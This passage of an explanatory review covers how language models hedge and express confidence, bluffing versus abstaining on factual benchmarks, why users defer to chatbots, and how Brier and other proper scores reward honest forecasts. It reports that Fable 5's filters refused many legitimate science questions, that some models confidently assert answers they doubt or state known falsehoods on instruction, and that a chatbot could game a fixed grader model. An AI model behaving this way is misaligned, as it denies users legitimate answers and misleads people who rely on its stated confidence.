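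The values didn't transfer well between sets of questions. The values Liu and Cohan worked out for GPT-5's hedges from some questions in a set were off by an average of 11 percentage points on other questions in the same set, and by 26 points on a different set. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average errors were smaller, at 8 and 12 points.

However, Gemini's hedges all had nearly the same value, with a standard deviation of only 8% of their average. Even the model with the most distinct hedges, Llama 3.1 8B, reached only 29%. When Liu and Cohan told models that they had good access to their own uncertainty, the hedges became less distinct in all four models they tried, and Llama's figure fell to 13%.

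From one set of questions to another, mainly the difference between hedging and not hedging stayed constant. Most models seemed to keep their hedges in roughly the same order, but Liu and Cohan had counted "no hedge" as one of the expressions. For Qwen3-32B, the correlation between the orders was 0.88 with "no hedge" included and 0.27 without it, where 1 means identical. So it is reasonable to be more careful with an answer that contains a hedge, but there is little point in puzzling over whether the model wrote "perhaps" or "probably".

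The hedges may be a little more meaningful than these results suggest. If a model gives the same answer nearly every time, its confidence will be high almost regardless of which word it uses. Liu and Cohan reply that confidence generally ranged from 0 to 1 within each set of questions, but a few unusual sentences would be enough to produce that range.

### Putting a known risk into words

Sometimes a model doesn't have to judge its own confidence, only explain a probability that another program has calculated. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) gave nine models lists of 100 estimates of the chance of an event, such as a flood or a patient having cancer. Each model chose one of seven terms for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". It also chose a term for how uncertain the estimates were. For example, if all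 100 estimates are close to 70%, the event is likely and the uncertainty is low.

GPT-5.4, the best model, was very good at the first task, so it could use something like Kent's chart when it had a number to translate. It always chose the same term for the same list, and scored 0.96 out of 1 for using stronger terms as the probability rose. Its choices were within 8 percentage points, on average, of the values experts attach to those terms. Most of the other models, nearly all of them small, were off by 24 to 41 points.

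On the second task, no model scored above 0.40, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.37. All the models kept choosing middling terms such as "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain". Telling them outright how concentrated the estimates were didn't help. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues connect this with language models' tendency to prefer noncommittal wording to a precise statement that could be clearly wrong.

That may be part of the explanation, but the test gave the models little reason to use the stronger terms. The standard deviation of the simulated estimates never exceeded about 7 percentage points, so "completely uncertain" would have been a strange description of any of them. Each prompt also contained only one list, with no others to show whether the researchers considered a spread of 2 points wide or narrow.

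The scoring made the problem worse by penalising unused terms. Under one version of the penalty, a model that used only two of the seven terms, in perfect order, would score 0.36. When the researchers measured uncertainty by the variance of the estimates instead, GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.37 to 0.57.

### Bluffing and abstaining among the leading models

The most useful comparison of leading models comes from Artificial Analysis, an independent AI testing company. Its benchmark asks hard factual questions about subjects including law, health, business and software. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating et al., 2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, argues that benchmarks should also measure whether a model abstains when it doesn't know enough. A right answer adds a point, a wrong one subtracts a point and an abstention scores nothing, so answering raises a model's score on average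 only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. The total runs from −100 to 100.

When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025), which meant they gave nearly as many wrong answers as right ones. Scores have since risen a great deal. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a harder version from October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54, Claude Opus 5.5 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 46.

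Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon reached those totals in very different ways. Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right. The table's approximate figures for Carbon come from its total and its hallucination rate of 11%, and those for Fable 5.1 come from its total and its accuracy of 68%, the highest of any model.

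| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or unanswered | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 |

When Fable 5.1 did not answer a question correctly, it gave a wrong answer about two-thirds of the time, compared with about one time in nine for Carbon. If a right answer is worth one point, Fable 5.1 is the better choice for someone who loses less than about half a point from each wrong answer. Above that, Carbon is better.

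A newer model can be more likely to guess when unsure than the one it replaces. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 got 67.2% of the questions right on the earlier version of the benchmark, up from 65.4% for Fable 5, but its hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. The two changes cancelled out, so the total score stayed the same.

Anthropic, which makes both models, reports much the same from its own tests of Mythos 5.1. Mythos and Fable are the same underlying model with different safeguards (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). On factual questions, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones, for a slightly lower net score. Kalai and colleagues would expect this from a developer that prioritizes accuracy, although the figures can't show why the model changed.

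A low hallucination rate can also mislead. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest in October, at 4%, but its total was not among the top three, so it can't have got more than about half the questions right. On the earlier version, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that must have declined nearly everything it didn't know. GPT-6 Astra had the highest total on that version, 44, one point ahead of Fable 5.1.

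### What Anthropic asks for and what it finds

*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, lists "not guessing when confidence is low" among the company's criteria for honesty. But when Anthropic tested Opus 5, it found "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. These cases are more troubling than ordinary mistakes because the model had some sign of its own doubt and didn't mention it.

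Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 was more willing than other recent Claude models to assert things it knew were false if its instructions asked for this and it judged the harm to be low. A chatbot built on such a model might therefore sound confident because the company that built it asked for confident answers.

In an exercise where teams of scientists used the latest version, Mythos 5.2, to plan biology research, it overestimated the novelty of minor variations on existing work. Anthropic's report, as Mowshowitz quotes it, calls the model "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty". No answer key covers this kind of question, and checking whether an idea is new may take an expert days of reading. Such overconfidence could therefore go unnoticed much longer than a wrong date, which a user can look up.

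### Where models hold back

Evasion is harder to count than bluffing because a balanced or cautious answer is sometimes the best one. *Wrong with Confidence* included 100 opinion questions, and the five models gave balanced answers 67.8% of the time when the question was complete. Liang and colleagues similarly found that weasel words were common in answers about politics. But neither result shows that a model evaded a question it could have answered.

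A fairer test would separate the factual part of a dispute from the part that depends on values. If someone asks whether voting should be compulsory, a model can reasonably give both sides. If they ask whether compulsory voting raises turnout, a reply that gives both sides equal weight is evasive, because there is clear evidence that it does.

Safety warnings are easier to count. *Wrong with Confidence* also asked 50 harmless questions about dangerous things, such as why nobody should mix bleach and ammonia. Warnings appeared in 90.8% of answers when the user gave no identity, 94.4% when the user claimed to be a physician, 89.6% for a pharmacology researcher and 99.2% for a patient. A warning that appears in about nine answers out of ten, whoever is asking, gives a physician very little information about the particular case. But it isn't necessarily evasive, because most people would expect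 an answer about bleach and ammonia to mention the danger, and a warning about harm doesn't weaken the claim it accompanies the way "may" does.

Models could also avoid commitment by giving long answers, since an answer that lists every possible cause of a headache will probably include the right one. On a separate set of 50 medical questions, the models averaged 188 words for an anonymous user and about 260 for one who claimed to be a patient, a physician or a researcher. The researchers measured only length, so the extra words could have been useful detail or more possibilities. On the incomplete questions, the models nearly always settled on one reading and answered that, which is some evidence that they don't habitually list possibilities, although those questions came with an instruction to be concise.

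The clearest cases of models holding back are refusals, which can depend on the subject rather than on what the model knows. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 with safety filters that blocked many legitimate science questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 56% when the testers counted refusals as failures, and 93% when an older, less capable model, Opus 4.8, answered the questions it refused. So on more than a third of the questions, Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 gave the right answer.

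A user can't tell from a refusal like that whether the question was too hard for the model. It would also distort any measure that treats abstaining as a sign of good judgment, because a filter that blocks biology questions reduces wrong answers about biology without making the model better at recognising what it doesn't know. Anthropic later changed the biology filters and said on its page for *Claude Fable 5.2* that the update had substantially reduced the number of harmless requests they blocked.

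## How users come to defer to AI advice

A chatbot's confident mistake does the most harm when someone accepts it. Deference means taking an adviser's answer in place of your own judgment, and it can begin with how you word the question.

If a friend has stopped replying to your messages, you might ask a chatbot about it. Cheng and colleagues sort such requests into eight roles for the chatbot. In four of them it acts as an oracle and supplies the judgment, while in the other four it gives you material for making your own.

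| What you need | Oracle role | Non-oracle role |
|---|---|---|
| To understand someone | Interpreter: "Is she angry with me?" | Contextualizer: "Why might a friend stop replying?" |
| To judge what happened | Evaluator: "Was I wrong to cancel?" | Deliberator: "How might each of us see this?" |
| To choose what to do | Decision-maker: "Should I apologise?" | Strategist: "What are my options?" |
| To write something | Ghost-writer: "Write her an apology." | Editor: "Make my apology shorter." |

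The researchers had an LLM judge sort about 68,000 public prompts into these roles. Most of the prompts came from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from February 2023 to May 2024, and the rest came from a smaller collection made in 2026. Most fitted none of the roles. Among those that did, the judge classed over 90% of the requests about beliefs (what someone meant, who was in the wrong) as seeking an oracle, compared with about half of the requests about what to do or write.

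During the WildChat period, the share of personal questions that were Interpreter or Evaluator requests grew, and the share that were Strategist requests fell. Better evidence of a trend comes from chat histories donated by 52 people, which contain about 140,000 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026. The share of oracle requests in these histories rose fairly steadily. All 52 people already used chatbots for personal matters, so their histories can't be used to estimate how common the habit is in the population.

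The label "oracle" also covers ordinary requests. Someone who has a chatbot write a text cancelling dinner counts as using a Ghost-writer, even if they don't think it is all-knowing. The labels describe only what people asked for, so they also cover someone who asks "Should I apologise?" and then ignores the answer.

The donors were poor judges of their own habits. Before they saw the analysis, they ranked the roles by how often they used them, and only 12 of the 52 put their most frequent role first. Overall, they ranked decision-maker fourth and deliberator second, but in their data decision-maker came first and deliberator second to last. Afterwards, 23 said they used AI more than they would like and 25 said the amount was about right. Only six leaned towards wanting a chatbot to tell them what to do.

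### What draws these questions to a chatbot

Cheng and colleagues point out that chatbots, besides being specific and confident, differ from old oracles in always being available. Availability is the bigger change, because the Zande poison oracle was just as definite. The Pythia took questions only nine days a year, whereas a chatbot answers at any hour and as often as a user asks, which makes it far easier to form a habit of consulting it.

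In an experiment testing whether people treat an AI differently from a person, 520 participants discussed a real decision they were unsure about. Some knew they were talking to an AI. The others thought they were talking to another participant, but it was actually an AI posing as one. Oracle requests made up 20.0% of messages from participants who knew they were talking to an AI and 11.1% of messages from those who thought they were talking to a person. The AI probably wrote differently when it was posing as a person, so the gap may partly reflect its style.

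People in the AI group had also described AI with a metaphor before the conversation, and those who chose warmer metaphors were more likely to make oracle requests.

The model's behaviour matters too. In an earlier three-week study, 1,015 people talked regularly to a chatbot that affirmed them, one that contradicted them, or a balanced one. Cheng and colleagues found that oracle requests made up 5.4% of messages to the affirming chatbot, 5.5% to the contradicting one and 4.4% to the balanced one. The differences are small, but flattery can't be the whole explanation, because the contradicting chatbot had the same effect. Talking to a chatbot that takes sides may simply lead people to ask it for verdicts.

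Developers can make a model less oracular by telling it that the user wants to work the matter out alone. But when researchers trained small models to reply this way, 200 crowdworkers preferred the original models' oracular replies, even though they picked the less oracular ones as more helpful for forming their own view. Developers who train on immediate preference will therefore tend to produce oracular models.

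### Giving up "I don't know"

People seem to find it hard to admit ignorance once they have seen an AI's answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. Participants were given six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that the AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

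In the first experiment (314 people), participants declined 36% of the questions when they had no AI and 6% when they could consult one. The AI sometimes failed to respond, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 310 people, using saved AI answers. Participants then declined 44% of the questions without AI and 3% when they could consult it.

The other three experiments tested whether money would make people more careful. Half of the participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

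| Experiment | Paid for accuracy? | Declined: no AI | Declined: AI | Right: no AI | Right: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment rule stated once, AI optional (812 people) | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Reminder with every question, AI optional (843 people) | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Reminder with every question, AI shown automatically (853 people) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
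| | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Payment helped a little. People who could choose whether to consult the AI did so less often, and those with access to it got more answers right. But people with access still declined far fewer questions than those without it, which cost them money. In the middle experiment, the percentages imply that a paid participant lost about 3 cents over the six questions without AI and about 36 cents with it, while declining every question would have cost nothing.

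Unpaid participants in the first of these three experiments also rated their confidence, which averaged 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But whether it is sensible to follow advice depends on what you have reason to expect. If you think a chatbot is right three times out of four, you should expect to gain 5 cents by repeating its answer. That expectation wasn't absurd, since the researchers found that leading models often got all but the hardest of these questions right. People do look careless in one respect, though. A 10-cent stake was enough to make them rely on the AI less, so some must have had doubts they hadn't bothered to act on.

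The design leaves other doubts about whether the results apply to everyday use. Nobody knows whether people would be as quick to stop saying "I don't know" with an AI that was usually right, or whether they would be more careful about a medicine than about a cartoon turtle. The study also didn't record whether participants looked anything up elsewhere.

### When the adviser declines to answer

If users rarely admit ignorance, a chatbot could do it for them, but withholding advice on some questions may also change how people take its advice on others. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues had 455 people make eight personal finance decisions. For each one, participants chose an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their choice. One group got advice every time, while the other saw "No advice available" on two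 of the middle four decisions. The researchers compared how often each group switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions.

Among the 115 people who rated their own financial skill highest, acceptance of the AI's advice was 38.2% if it had always advised and 53.3% if it had sometimes abstained. Among everyone else, acceptance was lower if the AI had sometimes abstained (68.1%, compared with 73.4%), although that difference could be due to chance. People's actual accuracy didn't predict how they reacted to the abstentions, so their reactions depended on how expert they felt.

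The self-rated experts also found the advice less tiring when they got less of it, and Wolczynski and colleagues think this is why they stayed receptive. But the researchers estimate that the lighter burden explains only about 2 of the 15 percentage points. Acceptance fell during the experiment among experts who got constant advice, and abstention seems to have prevented this decline.

These abstentions were random, although the researchers had told participants that the AI would give advice when it judged its input to be beneficial. Self-rated experts who experienced the abstentions became more willing to follow the AI than those who got constant advice, even though they had learned nothing about its accuracy. This did no harm in the study because all the advice was good, but with a worse adviser it would have led them to make more mistakes.

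### Friendliness, doubt and checking

A user who checks answers can defer quite safely, so it matters what prompts people to check. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six hard factual questions and a chatbot that answered three of them correctly. Participants could also use any other source, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

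Checking depended far more on the person than on the question. Eighty-two people visited a source that wasn't an AI on all six questions, and 63 never did. People who trusted chatbots more checked less, although the researchers measured trust after the task, which may have affected it. Participants were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right.

Half of the participants used a warm version of the chatbot, which opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. When the warm version was wrong, the odds that people agreed with it were about twice as high as with the neutral version, after allowing for other differences. The effect was weaker across right and wrong answers combined, and could be due to chance.

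Checking also helped less than one might hope. Visits to other AI tools were associated with higher accuracy, but visits to ordinary websites weren't. The study used questions chosen for their conflicting search results, so the finding may not apply to simpler facts.

Showing users how uncertain a model is doesn't reliably make them check its answers. In an experiment described in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty on individual words or pieces of words made people agree with the AI more. Marking it on the relations stated in an answer led people to click fewer links and search the web less. They seem to have used the markings in place of an outside check.

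Real conversations show a similar pattern. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined 489,283 exchanges from two collections of chats. Users who replied to a checkable claim or recommendation asked for support or disputed it 28.7% of the time. Expressions of uncertainty in the answer made them only slightly more likely to ask for support. Chat records miss anyone who checked in another tab, so the true rate of checking could be much higher.

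The chatbots gave users few ways to check their answers. Software flagged about 32% of the answers as appealing to research, experts or some other authority, or roughly 21% after correcting for false positives. Only 1.3% included a web address. An answer that mentions "studies" without identifying them sounds more authoritative, but the reader can't look them up.

### Does mystery make a chatbot seem more than human?

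The anthropologist Webb Keane and the legal scholar Scott Shapiro offer a more general explanation for deference in *Deus ex machina* (2023), which discusses "godbots", chatbots that answer as Jesus or Krishna or that settle moral dilemmas. They argue that people tend to see divinity in processes they can't explain. Nobody can fully explain how a large model reaches its answer, because any complete explanation would be as complicated as the model. The model also has no body and seems to know everything. When its answers sound certain too, people are tempted to treat it as they once treated gods.

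The argument doesn't require people to be religious. In the University of Michigan's *Are you there, AI?*, Keane says they only need to feel that AI surpasses humans. He adds that you can consider where a human adviser is coming from, but you can't see the human sources behind an algorithm's advice. This concealment resembles what Boyer calls ostensive detachment.

Some of the experiments fit this account. In one, people asked for more verdicts from an AI than from an adviser presented as human. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that people followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time. But the AI may have argued better than the humans, and neither experiment varied how mysterious the AI seemed.

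Other results are harder to reconcile with the idea that mystery persuades people. In another experiment, Jones and colleagues compared a conversation with an AI to a bare message stating which answer was correct. The message was more opaque because it gave no reasons, yet it persuaded people only 17% of the time, compared with 42% for the conversation. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, the people who made the most oracle requests described AI in warm terms, which suggests they saw it more as a trusted friend than as a remote god.

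*PaperTrail* (2026) summarises earlier research in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources they could verify made them rely less on wrong ones. Explanations should have reduced deference if opacity were its main cause.

Keane and Shapiro propose that chatbots show some of their evidence and make clear that their answers are only probabilities. The first proposal looks sound if users can inspect the evidence. The second has mixed support, because some displays of uncertainty reduce overreliance and others increase agreement. Their argument about certainty is stronger than their argument about mystery, and the point about certainty applies equally to a confident human expert whose reasoning anyone could follow.

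### Reliance that an error could change

Following an adviser without checking every answer is often reasonable. Most people can't repeat their doctor's tests, but they would change doctors if several diagnoses proved wrong. Such reliance depends on the adviser's record. Deference is a problem when a person would keep following the adviser however often it failed.

Jones and colleagues tested this with 420 students. Some talked with an AI about two-option questions on subjects such as physics and probability, while others got only the bare messages. The AI was either right on all of the first four questions or wrong on all four. On the fifth, it argued against a correct answer that the student felt very sure of. Half of the students learned the correct answer after each question. The table shows how many of the students who talked with the AI gave up their correct fifth answer.

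| | AI right four times | AI wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not learn them | 38% | 48% |

Students who could see the AI's track record used it. When students couldn't see it, an AI that had always been wrong was at least as persuasive as one that had always been right (the gap between 38% and 48% could be chance). The top row also shows that reasonable reliance carries a risk, because a good record made the AI's next falsehood much more convincing.

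Most of these students followed a bad adviser because they didn't know it was bad, whereas the Azande saw their oracle contradict itself and explained the contradictions away. Consistent with this, *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) cites a study in which obvious errors sharply reduced trust in an AI, and later corrections partly restored it.

Some users still deferred to an AI after seeing it fail. In an earlier experiment by Jones and colleagues, students who had seen the AI fail four times got a fifth question they felt unsure about, and 61% switched to its answer. About 40% would have switched by chance. Some people who use chatbots for fortune-telling are more like the Azande, because they blame the model or the prompt and keep their faith in the method.

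Feedback can fail in more than one way. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) distinguishes cases where people's stated beliefs about an AI don't change enough from cases where their beliefs change but they keep relying on it as before. Students who never learned the correct answers showed something like the second pattern. They noticed that the always-wrong AI made more mistakes than the always-right one, but followed it just as often.

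A user who wants to know which kind of reliance they have therefore needs to record both the chatbot's accuracy and their own behaviour. To measure accuracy, they could pick answers at random and check them against a source that doesn't depend on the same model. The sample needs to include answers that look fine, because checking only suspicious ones would miss the convincing errors. If the user counted only memorable successes, they would repeat the selective reporting that helped diviners.

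Ten checked answers are too few to separate a good adviser from a mediocre one. With twenty, a chatbot that is right 90% of the time has about an 87% chance of getting at least 17 right, compared with about 11% for one that is right 70% of the time. The questions should also be the kind the user normally asks, because accuracy on history is weak evidence of accuracy on tax.

For the second record, the user could write down their own answer before seeing the chatbot's, then note which one they used. If they find several errors but still switch to the chatbot's answer as often as before, they aren't relying on its track record. Memory isn't reliable enough for this, given how badly Cheng and colleagues' donors misjudged their own use.

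Neither record works for a question like "Was I wrong to cancel?", because no later event shows which answer was right. The user can still test whether the verdict depends on who is asking by starting a new chat and describing the quarrel as the friend would, with the same facts. If the chatbot sides with whoever is telling the story, its verdict doesn't indicate who was wrong.

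## Scoring answers so that empty ones lose

A user who records a chatbot's answers can work out how often it is right and, if it gives probabilities, how well calibrated it is. Neither figure measures whether the answers were worth having. If about 30% of harvests fail, an adviser who gives every harvest a 30% chance of failing is well calibrated. A useful score has to give more credit to an adviser who can tell bad years from good ones.

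### The Brier score

Forecasters usually score probabilities with the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1.

Suppose half of 100 yes-or-no questions turn out to be yes. A forecaster who always says 50% is off by 0.5 each time, so their Brier score, which is the average squared error, is 0.25. (The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* calls this forecaster a "fence-sitter".) Another forecaster says 80% for half of the questions and 20% for the rest, and the outcome they favour happens 80% of the time. They are off by 0.2 on 80 questions and by 0.8 on 20, so they score 0.16. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second forecaster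 does better because a lower score is better.

In 1973 Allan Murphy showed where the difference comes from. As *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) recounts, he split the score into calibration, resolution and uncertainty:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution

Uncertainty depends only on the questions. It is *q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the share of events that happen, or 0.25 for an even split. The other two parts require grouping the forecasts by stated probability, with all the 80% forecasts in one group and all the 20% forecasts in another. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and the share of its events that happened. Resolution is the average squared gap between that share and the overall share. The fence-sitter has only one group, so their resolution is 0. In the other forecaster's two groups, 80%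 and 20% of the events happened. Each share is 0.3 away from the overall 50%, so their resolution is 0.09. Their calibration error is 0, so their score is 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16.

Real forecasters use many different probabilities, so each group has to cover a range of them. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, sorts each agent's 350 predictions into ten such ranges. The three parts then add up to the Brier score to within about 0.002.

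High resolution isn't enough either. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out that it ignores direction, so someone who gives 0% to everything that happens and 100% to everything that doesn't has the highest resolution possible. Their calibration error is 1, and so is their Brier score. (A client who kept records could still do very well by believing the opposite.)

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models, without internet access, on 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. On events that Claude Opus could not have read about in training, its Brier score was 0.193, which is uncertainty (0.215) plus calibration error (0.012) minus resolution (0.034). The model's knowledge removed about a sixth of the uncertainty, but poor calibration cancelled a third of that gain. Someone who ignored the questions and always forecast the overall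 share of yeses would have scored about 0.216, which is better than the small model Qwen2.5-7B's score of 0.234.

Dividing a forecaster's score by that baseline and subtracting the result from 1 gives a skill score. It is 36% for the forecaster who says 80% or 20%, about 11% for Opus, and zero for an adviser who only repeats the overall rate.

### Why honesty gets the best score

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. The Brier score is strictly proper. Someone who thinks an event has probability *p* and reports *r* has an expected score of

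*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)²

The last term is zero only when *r* equals *p*. A forecaster who believes 70% expects a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 70%, but 0.25 for reporting 50% and 0.30 for claiming certainty. The other term, *p*(1 − *p*), shrinks as *p* approaches 0 or 1, so a forecaster can also lower the expected penalty by finding out more before answering.

Some sensible-looking scores lack this property. Suppose a forecaster's score is the probability they gave to whatever happened. Someone who believes 70% then expects 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 from an honest report and 0.70 from claiming 100%, so the rule rewards exaggeration.

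Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds use this rule as their example of an improper one in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*. They also proposed a "Brier Index", which is 1 minus the square root of the Brier score, expressed as a percentage. Always saying 50% earns 50%, and perfect foresight 100%. They wrote that the index, like the Brier score, was strictly proper. A reader objected that on a single question it is the same as the improper rule, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which had published the proposal, admitted the mistake. The flaw does little harm in practice, because the index ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score, and over hundreds of questions they gain almost nothing by exaggerating.

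### How well models forecast

The institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who excelled in earlier forecasting tournaments. Some of its questions come from data series such as share prices, and others from prediction platforms. In March 2026 the superforecasters scored 70.6% on the Brier Index and the best AI systems scored 67.9%. A straight-line projection showed the AI systems catching up in May 2027.

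They took about four months. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. One system, from Cassi AI, ranked above them on questions from prediction platforms, which often need judgment about one-off events. Unlike Li and colleagues' models, it can search for recent news and combine forecasts from several models. The human forecasts date from 2024, so the institute had to extrapolate how the superforecasters would have done on newer questions.

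A second contest, run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, had a similar result. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question on Metaculus's own scale, a gap that could easily be chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Individual skill still mattered, since four of the ten professionals beat every bot.

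These benchmarks ask for a probability because a yes-or-no answer hides how confident a model is. As Li and colleagues note, models that give an event 55% and 95% make the same yes-or-no prediction, but the 95% forecast is much further off if the event doesn't happen. The benchmarks also have to turn loose questions into statements that can be judged true or false. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) split "Who will win the 2025–26 NBA Championship?" into separate statements, such as that the Boston Celtics will win. It scored models on 72,136 such statements from 1,367 events.

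Their models could also see the betting market's current prices. A model that copied those prices would get a respectable Brier score without adding any new information, so Yang and colleagues compare each model with the market and count only a better score as an advantage. What counts as an empty answer depends on the baseline, which might be the usual failure rate for a farmer and is the current price for a trader.

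### Turning prose into probabilities

Chatbots rarely give a percentage unless asked. To score ordinary prose, a grader can translate its hedges into numbers, much as Kent's chart did for intelligence reports.

In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) had four models write answers at five levels of confidence and paid people to rate how confident 10,000 of the answers sounded, from 0 to 100. They then trained a small program to predict the ratings. On its test phrases, the program was typically off by about 7 points, compared with about 14 for GPT-5, and it ran in seconds at almost no cost.

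The program measured an average gap of 48 percentage points between how confident GPT-5-mini's answers on SimpleQA sounded and how often they were right. When the researchers told the model to hedge if it was unsure, the gap fell to 34 points.

The 7-point error makes the method look more accurate than it is, because the researchers had removed most of the disagreement between raters. Each phrase had five ratings. The researchers dropped every rating that fell too far from what careful raters typically gave at that level of confidence, which left about a quarter of the 50,000 ratings. They then tested the program only on the 1,622 phrases that still had at least three. Some of the dropped ratings came from careless workers, including people who gave 100 to a flat refusal to answer, but others may have come from careful people who read the words differently.

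Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, treat such differences as part of what a phrase means. They describe each statement by a spread of probabilities that readers might take from it, with an average and a measure of how far readers agree. They also look at whole statements, because a sentence can contain several hedges that affect one another. (Language models stood in for the readers in their experiments.)

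Scoring each reader's interpretation separately penalizes an adviser for wording that people understand differently, while scoring the average interpretation does not. Suppose half the readers of "a serious possibility" take it to mean 20% and the other half 80%, the range Kent found among his own colleagues. The average is 50%, which has a squared error of 0.25 whether or not the event happens. But no reader believes 50%. If we score each reader separately, half are off by 0.2 and half by 0.8, so the average squared error is 0.34. The extra 0.09 is the variance of the interpretations.

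A more basic weakness of translating hedges into numbers is that it measures how sure an answer sounds, not what it claims. "The harvest will almost certainly be poor" would get a high probability, but nobody could say which harvests that probability covers, because "poor" is undefined.

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) has a reader use an answer to make a forecast about a related question, then scores the answer by that forecast under a strictly proper scoring rule. On average, an answer scores highest when it leads the reader to the true probabilities. For the farmer, the grader would show someone only the adviser's reply and ask, "What is the chance that this harvest will bring in less than half the usual grain?"

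If the grader also asks for the reader's probability before the reader sees the reply, an empty answer scores exactly zero. In the table, the reader starts at the usual 30%, and the true chance of failure this year is 70%. The last three columns show how much each reply improves the reader's Brier score.

| Reply | Reader's new estimate | Harvest fails | Harvest survives | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
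| "Much depends on the weather." | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "It may well fail." | 50% | +0.24 | −0.16 | +0.12 |
| "There is a 70% chance that it will fail." | 70% | +0.40 | −0.40 | +0.16 |
| "It will fail." | 100% | +0.49 | −0.91 | +0.07 |

"It may well fail" scores quite well here because this reader took it as a warning, but it would score nothing with a reader who dismissed it.

The method depends heavily on the reader. A reader who already knows Einstein's birthday learns nothing from a correct answer, so the reader must not already know the facts being tested. A language model is a cheaper reader than a person but may interpret hedges differently. If a developer trained a chatbot against one fixed reader model, the chatbot could learn phrases that lead that model to the right number but mean little to anyone else. The grader should also hide the test question from the chatbot until it has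 written its answer, or the chatbot may focus on that question and neglect the rest of the answer.

### Paying for detail

When the uncertainty is about how much detail to give, a grader can score the detail directly. For their work on coarse answers, Ellinger and Groh give 0 for abstaining, −1 for any error, and for a correct answer the share of the original uncertainty that it removes. For dates, that share is

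log(starting range ÷ remaining range) ÷ log(starting range ÷ one day)

The scoring starts from a range of 1,000 years. Naming the right century cuts this to 100 years and earns 0.18. Naming the right decade earns another 0.18, and so does naming the right year, because each is a tenfold cut. Naming the right day earns the remaining 0.46.

Suppose a model is 40% sure that Einstein was born on 14 March 1879, 90% sure of the year and 99% sure of the century. If a correct answer earns *G* points and a wrong one loses 1, an answer that is right with probability *p* has an expected score of *pG* − (1 − *p*).

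| Answer | Chance of being right | Credit if right | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "14 March 1879" | 40% | 1.00 | −0.20 |
| "1879" | 90% | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| "The nineteenth century" | 99% | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| "Some time in the past thousand years" | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | – | 0 | 0 |

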